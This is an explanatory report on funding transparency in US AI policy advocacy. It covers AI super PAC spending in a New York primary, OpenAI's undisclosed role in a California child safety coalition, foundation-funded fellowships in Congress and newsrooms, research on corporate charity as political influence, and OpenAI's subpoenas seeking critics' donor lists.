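Other findings depended on reporters' questions or on what the groups chose to disclose. Anthropic announced its gifts voluntarily and explained the restriction when a journalist asked. Campaign Legal Center cites Wired's reporting that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the US AI industry. No election filing would have revealed those payments. Despite months of press attention, Public First Action's other donors remain unidentified.

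### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law regulating AI. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, about 42 percent of everything they spent in primaries. Transformer's pages give a higher total of $23.2 million, with $15.0 million from Jobs and Democracy in support and $8.2 million from Think Big in opposition. On either count, Bores's supporters spent considerably more than the industry network did, but he lost to Micah Lasher.

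The AI money became a subject of the campaign. Newspapers covered the race as a clash between AI interests, and Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Earlier in the spring, advocacy groups had urged some Democrats to reject support from Leading the Future. The groups could point to specific investors and an OpenAI executive because the filings listed them. Critics of the money supporting Bores had much less information about who provided it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July, after the primary, that Jobs and Democracy had received nearly $10 million from Public First Action between April and June.

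There is no good evidence that information about funders changed how people voted in the primary. Data for Progress later polled over 3,000 people in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa who were likely to vote, and about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. But a super PAC that campaigns for tougher AI rules commissioned the poll, and the question was about a hypothetical candidate. For this information to change votes in a real race, voters would have to learn who funded the ads and care about that more than about everything else they knew about the candidates. The experiments on party and policy cues suggest that many would not.

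Some observers think public hostility to AI persuaded the networks to stay out of contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI that threatened their jobs. If that hostility did keep the networks out, disclosure may have played a part, since candidates would have less reason to fear being linked to AI money if nobody could trace it.

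Neither network has confirmed this explanation. Leading the Future's spokesperson said in July that its money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A network with that goal has good reason to support candidates in safe seats, because they are likely to win and the primary is often the only stage at which outside money can affect who holds the seat.

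## OpenAI's child safety coalition in California

In early 2026, OpenAI paid for and ran a California campaign on children's use of AI chatbots through a committee named the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. State records identified the company as a sponsor from January, but some of the child safety groups that the coalition approached told the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, that they had not known OpenAI was paying, and at least two withdrew. The coalition's prospective supporters had not seen the filing that named its funder, whereas in the safety side's super PAC network, no filing named most of the donors.

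### Two rival ballot measures become one

The dispute began with a bill to restrict how AI chatbots interact with children, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advocates for children's safety online, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The same month, Newsom signed a different bill, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

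Common Sense Media responded to the veto by proposing a ballot measure with similar provisions. In December, OpenAI proposed a competing measure that largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Each had a clause providing that the measure with the most "yes" votes would win. Local News Matters reports that critics considered OpenAI's move manipulative and thought the company wanted to block stronger protections.

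On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot developers to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, and made companies undergo independent safety audits. It dropped two bans from Common Sense Media's original proposal, one on students' smartphones in schools and one on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. The measure needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November ballot.

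Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the merged measure, that it welcomed OpenAI's support, and that competing measures would have confused voters. It also said it would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Credibility is a normal reason to form a coalition, but it is also why the funder's name matters, since people who trust a children's charity may not trust a chatbot company as much.

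Two advocacy groups that had sponsored earlier California technology laws, CITED and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and left out emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone, and warned that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it. Common Sense Media did not directly address the letter's concerns, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

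### What California requires of ballot committees

California's rules for ballot committees are stricter than most federal rules on advocacy. Three of the state's rules matter here, and its Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) explains them in its guidance.

The first concerns the committee's name, which must identify its sponsors. FPPC's *Sponsored Committee Qualification and Naming Requirements Fact Sheet* (2020) lists "Consumers", "Taxpayers" and "Coalition of Charities" among terms too vague to identify a group of sponsors.

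Another rule requires ads to name their funders. Under FPPC's *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024), a ballot measure ad must carry the words "Ad paid for by" and the committee's name, followed by its top three contributors of $50,000 or more. Under FPPC's *Independent Expenditure Ads on Ballot Measures* (2023), a committee allowed to shorten its name on an ad must still keep the part that identifies the sponsor. If OpenAI's measure had reached the ballot, voters would have seen the company's name on the committee's ads.

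The last rule applies to limited liability companies that sponsor committees. Since 2022, they have had to file an ownership statement, Form 409, that lists every member with at least a 10 percent stake and every member that contributed at least $10,000 of capital in the previous 12 months.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", which appears to be cut off, so a reader cannot tell who the other sponsors were. The form is dated January 8, the day before the merger announcement, and OpenAI's Ann O'Leary signed it on January 22. Readers can trace the sponsoring company's ownership through two layers, because the form lists OpenAI Global, LLC as the 99 percent owner of that company, OpenAI OpCo, and names Microsoft and OAI Corporation as members of OpenAI Global.

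The form does not show how much OpenAI gave the committee. The figure usually cited is $10 million. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* describes this as a pledge that the Wall Street Journal reported in January and says the amount actually paid was unclear. The Standard reported that all of the coalition's money came from OpenAI.

### The notice that disappeared

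After the critics' letter, the measure's backers put it on hold and tried to get the legislature to adopt a similar framework. The coalition launched publicly on March 17. By then its messages had changed, as Zukas (2026) explains in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, a detailed summary of the Standard's report. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the account of the messages is specific.

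| When | Document or message | How OpenAI appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Common Sense Media's press release | As a partner supporting the measure |
| January 22 | Ownership form for the state | As a sponsor, in the committee's registered name |
| February | Emails to child safety groups | Only in fine print on an attached flyer |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse policy principles | Not at all |
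| From March 17 | Coalition's website | Not on the homepage or the membership page |

In the February emails, the coalition called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". This was defensible in the everyday sense of the phrase, because Common Sense Media had written the measure. But the state's records used "sponsored by" for OpenAI, so a recipient who relied on the email would have had the wrong idea of who was paying.

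The funding notice therefore disappeared at about the time the campaign left the ballot, probably because of how California law defines an "advertisement." According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *AB 1217* (2019), the term means a general or public communication that a committee pays for to support or oppose a candidate or a ballot measure. A flyer promoting the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act fits that description fairly well. In March, the coalition instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety." If the definition has not changed since 2019, a message about principles for the legislature is not an advertisement, so the same committee could email the same people with the same company's money without having to list its top funders.

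It is also possible that the law did not require the February notice. The FPPC's *What is a Ballot Measure Committee* advises that a proposal becomes a "measure", and reporting applies, once "petitions hit the street". Supporters told reporters they expected to start collecting signatures in February, but they may have shelved the measure first. An email to a few selected organizations also might not count as a "general or public" communication. If the notice was not required, the committee's lawyers may have added it as a precaution and left it out once the ballot campaign stopped.

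Lobbying law would not have filled the gap. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists, or that spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation, to file quarterly reports with the state. Like the federal rule on naming coalition members, this requirement produces a government record after the work has begun. A report due after the quarter ended would have come too late for a group that received an email in March and had a week to decide whether to sign.

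Washington State's 2023 law on grassroots campaigns comes closer, because it requires the messages themselves to name their funders. But the coalition was asking organizations to lend their names, not urging residents to contact legislators, and it is less clear that a similar law would cover such a request.

None of this shows that OpenAI moved to the legislature to avoid the notice. Common Sense Media had said from the start that it might use the legislature, and critics were attacking the measure. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law that Newsom signed, had also argued that lawmakers should handle the issue in public hearings. These were sufficient reasons to change course, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of substitution.

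### Who knew, and who should have known

Two of the 14 organizations listed as members at the coalition's launch resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. A third told the Standard that it first heard of the connection when the reporter called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined to join. In *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, Wilkins quotes Golin as saying that OpenAI should not write its own rules for dealing with children.

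Wilkins also writes that the groups had no indication of OpenAI's role, which goes further than Zukas's account of the flyer. Both accounts could be true if some groups were contacted only in March. Either way, fine print on an attachment is easy to miss when the email gives a different name.

OpenAI's best defense is that its involvement was largely public. It had announced its support for the measure in January, news organizations had covered the announcement, and the coalition had almost the same name as the measure. A professional advocate could have searched for the committee in state records, but only after suspecting that the group was a registered political committee, and the emails and website gave little reason to suspect that. OpenAI could have disclosed its involvement in one line of an email. The company had also subpoenaed funding records from some of its critics, which makes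 it harder to argue that it thought funders' identities were unimportant.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication. In their statements about the partnership, OpenAI and Common Sense Media did not explain why the coalition left OpenAI's name out of the March emails.

Even people who knew that OpenAI was involved could misunderstand its role. NBC Bay Area reported that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer would have assumed that OpenAI had joined an existing group. A membership list with OpenAI as one of 15 names would have given a similar impression, so a useful notice would have had to state that OpenAI was funding the coalition.

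The resignations are some of the most direct evidence that information about a funder can change what people do. Unlike the respondents in most of the experiments on campaign ads, these organizations had made a real decision, and they reversed it after learning that OpenAI was paying for the coalition. The numbers are small, though, and the groups learned at the same time that the coalition had not told them about the funding. Wood's respondents also reacted strongly to rule-breaking itself, and some of the groups might have stayed if the first email had named OpenAI. It's also unclear how many of the other 12 members already knew about the funding.

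The funder's name was probably more useful in March, when the notice disappeared, than in February. A ballot measure has a text, so CITED could object to its definition of "severe harms" without considering who had paid for the campaign. Broad principles don't settle what the eventual bill will contain. A group that endorses them has to trust whoever will turn them into legislation, so it needs to know who is in charge.

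The coalition also hoped to persuade legislators. A list of 14 child safety organizations suggests to a lawmaker that independent experts have examined a proposal and agree with it. If the organizations don't know who is paying, the lawmaker can't find out by asking them. In its emails, the coalition had described Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told The Standard that they had not discussed any bill with it. One office did not know who the coalition's members were. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told The Standard that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", the practice of making a funded campaign look like a grassroots movement.

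Critics also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs World, which sells a product for verifying people's ages and could gain customers from a law requiring age checks. The size of this benefit is speculative, since the measure required developers to estimate users' ages and they might have done so with their own technology. A notice naming OpenAI would have revealed this interest only to readers who already knew about Altman's role at World.

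### What became of the proposal

The measure never reached voters. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it fully. They argued that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules. They could make the second argument because OpenAI's role in the measure was public, which may have given the company a reason to keep its name out of what came next.

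The legislature passed its own bill, SB 1119, by Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In an August 28 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" the bill. Newsom signed it on September 10. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

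That last provision addresses one of the main objections to the ballot measure, and lawmakers can amend an ordinary statute more easily than a measure in the state constitution. The critics got much of what they had asked for, but probably not because of the reporting on who funded the coalition. The campaign had already turned to the legislature before the Standard's article appeared on April 1, and Bauer-Kahan had written the vetoed bill long before the coalition existed.

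## Grants to AI policy fellowships, newsrooms and think tanks

Charitable grants can influence policy more gradually than OpenAI's child safety coalition, which existed for a single campaign. They fund people who advise legislators, report on AI or write policy research. Two fellowship programs, Horizon and Tarbell, have drawn criticism for taking money from a foundation concerned about the dangers of AI. AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation also give to newsrooms, universities and civil society groups, though the amounts are harder to find.

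The foundation behind the two fellowships is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and made its early grants to both programs under that name. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Why lobbying and election reports omit these grants

A fellow in a Senate office works for the senator and has no client, so no lobbying report is due. Reporters and think tanks that publish research are writing for the public, so they don't have to report that work as lobbying either. A think tank that does lobby can omit from its reports any funders who take no part in the lobbying. None of this work supports or opposes a candidate, so no one has to report it to the FEC.

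That leaves tax returns, which list foundations' grants and the larger grants of public charities. But a company that gives directly does not have to disclose the recipients (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*). US corporations gave about $17.8 billion to charity in 2014, and only $5.5 billion of it went through their foundations.

Records of charitable gifts that please a politician can be hard to find. The foundations of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all gave to a farmworker housing charity that Senator Patty Murray helped establish, but only JPMorgan disclosed its gifts in reports to the Senate.

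### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and pays for them to spend one or two years in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows this way. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation.

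Much of this was public. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $2,869,940 for fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy and says the money went to fellows and some of their hosts. An Open Philanthropy grant page names individual fellows and their workplaces, which included a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department and the Brookings Institution. Horizon publishes a list of its fellows and placements, and its recruiting post, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, directs applicants to that list.

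These records are more useful to a reporter investigating Horizon than to someone who meets a fellow in a Senate office and assumes the Senate pays the fellow's salary. The office presumably knows who pays, so constituents, lobbyists and staff from other offices are the most likely to be misled.

Critics have disagreed about which way the fellows would push policy. Those in the Politico article feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies, and the article noted that Horizon's backers had ties to leading AI firms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* also notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. By 2025, the criticism came largely from people who thought the network was too hard on the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed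 fellows in key government offices, secured influence* stressed Horizon's links to supporters of limits on chip exports and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Readers therefore needed to know what a funder wanted, as well as its name, to tell which policies to be suspicious of.

Horizon's supporters argue that lawmakers need the fellows' expertise because they struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had completed the program had stayed in policy or public service. This is good evidence that Horizon supplies the government with skilled people. It also means that whoever chooses the fellows can have influence long after the grant runs out. But neither critics nor supporters point to a bill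 that a fellow changed to suit a funder.

Horizon's finances have become harder to trace as it has grown. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The largest grantmaker was Good Ventures ($11.8 million), followed by the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million). The last two sponsor donor-advised funds, accounts at a public charity whose holders recommend grants. The sponsor's tax return shows the grant but not whose account it came from, so up to $14.0 million, nearly half of the total, may have come from donors whom the filings don't identify. A super PAC's report similarly doesn't identify the original donors when it names a 501(c)(4) group as the donor.

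### Tarbell's fellows and the notice at NBC

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays for them to cover AI. According to its recruiting post, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the placements last nine months, and recent hosts include The Guardian, Bloomberg, Time and NBC News.

In the fall of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about legal demands that OpenAI had sent to nonprofits critical of it. One of the nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, warns about AI risks and had given money to Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and that NBC then quietly added a notice to the article. The notice disclosed that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell, according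 to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

This notice was good because it explained how the money connected a subject of the story to its author, but it came too late for people who had already read the article. Tarbell publishes a list of its funders, so NBC could have found the connection before publication. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11 funders and dates the Future of Life Institute's support to 2024, but gives no amounts. Readers can't tell from it whether the institute provided 1 percent of Tarbell's budget or a third.

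Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced a grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, which ran the Tarbell fellowship at the time. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces a later version of the grant page that gives the amount as $999,000. The page lists the grant under a program for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". A newsroom considering a fellow might want to know this, because the goal concerns the debate over AI and not just journalism. Tarbell also tells applicants in its recruiting post that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

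Critics told Tani that news organizations were accepting free labor and favoring an ideology in return. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that funders have no say over the fellows' work and that the host newsroom's editors control assignments. He also said OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it plays no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company confirmed that the fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors.

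OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting, and readers can check a story about legal documents against the documents. But even when newsrooms have editorial independence, a funder can increase coverage of AI risks by paying for more reporters who are interested in them. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Comparing the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat would be a better test of the funding's influence than either side's assurances.

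There is some evidence that the funders don't control everything Tarbell produces. Tani found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI, and that others criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Transformer nevertheless criticized Public First Action, the main campaign group on the safety side, for hiding its donors.

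Tani still advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view on the subject they cover. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. A specialist in nonprofit media ethics declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

### Company money in newsrooms and universities

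OpenAI and Microsoft also pay for fellows in newsrooms. In October 2024, they backed a $10 million program run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reports that each company committed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for its own software. Each of the first five newsrooms, which included The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times, received $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024).

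These fellows help newsrooms use AI and don't report on it. ProPublica, which joined later, planned to build a system that sorts tips from readers, according to the Lenfest Institute's *Five news organizations to join Lenfest Institute AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*. This is an important difference from Tarbell, because OpenAI is not paying the salary of anyone who covers it. But a newsroom that relies on a company's cash and software may hesitate to criticize that company. A disclosure rule limited to reporters' salaries would cover Tarbell's money but not OpenAI's.

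OpenAI has since expanded this work. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports the renewal in July, when several newspapers were suing the company for copyright infringement. Below the story, Axios disclosed that OpenAI licenses part of Axios' archive and helps fund its expansion into new cities. Unlike NBC's notice, this disclosure covered money going to the news organization itself. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a program of tools and training with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University.

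The amounts of philanthropic grants to universities and think tanks are easier to find than those of AI companies' direct grants, which the companies can keep private. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship 2021* puts the cost of one fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy at $246,564. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress* copies a record of $9.3 million in general support over three years for that think tank, which works on science and technology policy. Anyone who adds up the public records will therefore tend to overestimate philanthropy's share of the money behind AI policy research and underestimate the industry's.

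### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of the company that makes ChatGPT. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) valued the foundation's assets in January at about $130 billion, most of it a 26 percent stake in the company. That made it the largest nonprofit in the United States. All but one of its board members also sat on the company's board.

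Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that requires most large private foundations to pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. On assets of $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion a year, although the foundation could not easily raise that much from shares in a private company. It made $7.5 million in grants in 2024. In December 2025, it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits working on subjects such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. It has also pledged $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI, but OpenAI declined to give a timetable.

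Critics worry more about the foundation's independence than about secrecy, since it announced its grants and its name makes its tie to OpenAI obvious. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Others accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" when it offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI. They argued that such a small program could give researchers conflicts of interest while leaving the largest risks unstudied. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defends the tie to the company, arguing that OpenAI's commercial success will pay for more philanthropy.

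In the December round, PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000. It belonged at the time to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that had campaigned against the company's restructuring. PICO's director said that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This counts in the foundation's favor, but it is early evidence, because a grant is more likely to affect a group's behavior when the group wants it renewed.

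### Voluntary lists of funders

Newsrooms already have a standard for naming donors. The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year and avoids anonymous gifts. It also gives supporters no right to review or edit its work. The Institute for Nonprofit News promotes a common policy on editorial independence. Proof News and AJI, the publisher of NOTUS, subscribe to it.

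The table compares how much outsiders can learn about the funding of several organizations in the AI debate.

| Organization | Who the funders are | How much they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | 11 funders listed | Years only, though Coefficient Giving publishes its own grants |
| Horizon | 11 grantmakers, from tax filings | Yes, but up to $14.0 million has no identified original donor |
| Lenfest AI program | OpenAI and Microsoft | Yes, with cash and software credits listed separately |
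| Axios | OpenAI, in a notice with the story | No |
| Proof News | Six supporters, including the company DuckDuckGo | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Mainly its stake in OpenAI | Yes, as an estimated value |

Neither side of the debate is consistently more open. The most complete information comes from funders that publish the amount and purpose of each grant, as Coefficient Giving does. Recipients' lists tend to name every funder but omit the amounts, perhaps because the newsroom standard requires only names. If the lists also gave a range for each funder, such as "$100,000 to $500,000", readers would know which funders a group depends on.

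### Do companies use charity to please legislators?

We know from these disputes who paid whom, but not whether the money changed anything. The best evidence on that comes from studies of large corporations' foundations. For the 2020 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi used the tax returns of 324 foundations from 1998 to 2014 to examine whether a company gives more to charities in a legislator's district when that legislator becomes more useful to the company.

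To measure how useful a House member was to a company, the economists compared the issues in the company's lobbying reports with the member's committee assignments. If a bank lobbies on financial regulation and a member joins the Financial Services Committee, that member becomes more useful to the bank. The economists then looked at whether a company's giving to a member's district changed when the member's usefulness did. They compared each pairing of company and district with itself over time, so a bank's long-standing attachment to its home city could not explain the result.

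Companies' charitable giving rose with members' committee assignments, as did donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which give directly to candidates. Both kinds of giving to a district fell when its member left Congress and later recovered. In a separate test, charities with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as others of similar size and type.

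To estimate how much charity was political, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that PAC donations are entirely political and that a committee seat makes both kinds of giving more valuable to the same degree. A 10 percent increase in the number of relevant issues was associated with about 6.4 percent more PAC money and 0.4 percent more charity. Dividing the second response by the first gives the political share:

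0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3 percent

The 95 percent confidence interval is 2.7 to 10.4 percent. Applied to all US corporate giving in 2014, the central estimate comes to $1.13 billion, about two and a half times annual PAC contributions and 35 percent of federal lobbying spending.

The evidence that companies direct some charity toward useful legislators is stronger than the dollar figure. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money by twice as much as that of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6 percent. The $1.13 billion estimate also relies on the assumption that companies' direct gifts, which the economists could not observe, are as political as those from their foundations. Direct gifts may be more political, since a company that wanted to hide its motives would avoid giving through its foundation, whose grants are public. The study did not measure what companies got in return.

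### Grantees who comment on their donors' regulations

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a related study, is closer to the disputes over AI because it examines what grantees say. It matches grants from corporate foundations with public comments submitted on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Agencies must consider such comments before adopting a regulation. The data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

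In a given year, the average chance that a particular company and a particular nonprofit commented on the same proposal was 0.175 percent. A grant from the company to the nonprofit in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent of the average. Under the strictest controls, the increase was 46 percent. Grants made the year after the comments were not associated with an increase, which makes it less likely that the companies were rewarding nonprofits for help already given.

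The economists also used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a grant, a nonprofit's comments were closer in wording to its donor's than usual for that pair, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation. This change was small and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to a company's comments when one of its recent grantees had commented.

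Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. A nonprofit might change its position to get a company's money, or the company might fund a nonprofit that already agrees with it so that the group can speak up. The statistics can't fully separate these explanations. Comparing each company-nonprofit pair with itself over time rules out a constant level of agreement, but the company might still have noticed a new shared interest and funded the group just before the comment period.

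Individual cases suggest both happen. A Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities if it wanted the money. Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes access to home loans, and a year later both objected to a rule they thought would make mortgages harder to get. Greenlining could easily have reached that view on its own.

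A company's grants could mislead an official even if they only help groups that already agree with the company to comment. If ten nonprofits support its position but only the three it funds can afford to comment, the agency hears only from three groups that appear independent. When AT&T sought approval to buy T-Mobile, several of its grantees, including a homeless shelter in Louisiana and the gay rights group GLAAD, wrote to the regulator in support without mentioning the money. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported the connection. If each letter had named AT&T as a funder, the regulator could have discounted the letters, whether or not the money had changed anyone's mind.

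The studies cover companies with products to protect, so the percentages may not apply to a foundation like Coefficient Giving, which has different reasons for giving and openly selects groups that share its concern about AI. But choosing groups that already agree can affect which arguments officials hear most often. Coefficient Giving publishes enough about its grants for researchers to run the same test on comments about AI rules. To test direct gifts from AI companies, researchers would first need the companies to publish a list of those gifts.

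## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics and the law of donor privacy

If a nonprofit doesn't name its donors, a legal opponent can try to identify them through the courts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It asked many of them to identify everyone who had ever given them money. The Supreme Court has protected lists of a group's supporters since 1958, because people may stop supporting a cause if its opponents can learn their names. But it has also upheld most laws requiring disclosure of political donors, so anyone designing a disclosure rule for AI advocacy needs to know how the two groups of cases differ.

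### What OpenAI asked for

The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI had put business ahead of its commitment to benefit humanity, and offered $97.4 billion for the company the following February. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April, accusing Musk of harassing it. It later told the court that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the bid, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI suspected that Musk, Zuckerberg or both were also funding the nonprofits' campaigns.

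The subpoena recipients ranged from the San Francisco Foundation, a large grantmaker, to the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) also lists the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō and Encode.

Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had helped draft SB 53, California's transparency law for advanced AI. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A post by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine requests in Encode's subpoena, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had made public. Six of them concerned Musk, Meta, the Future of Life Institute or a bid for OpenAI. The other three were much broader:

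- documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, with the name of every contributor and the amount and date of each gift
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

Encode received these requests in August, before the governor signed SB 53. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

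OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon argued that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas routine in a lawsuit and said a request for "all" documents is standard language that the two sides' lawyers then negotiate down.

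This explains some of the requests better than others. One of the six narrower requests already covered any gift Musk had made to Encode "directly or indirectly". A full donor list could still have helped OpenAI, because a group may not know who is behind a gift made through a donor-advised fund or a company. But OpenAI could have asked Musk, who was a party to the lawsuit, which groups he had funded. The list would also have exposed every donor with no connection to him. And Musk's possible involvement can't justify asking for everything about SB 53.

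Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who had worked with several of the groups, pointed out that at least three of the other recipients had filed no brief in Musk's case. They had all campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon replied that their campaigns had backed Musk's position and raised the same question about funding.

The groups denied that Musk or Meta was behind them. Encode said Musk did not fund it and it had never spoken to him. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said its tax return showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year, so any funding from Musk would have to have been small. Musk had, however, publicly given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

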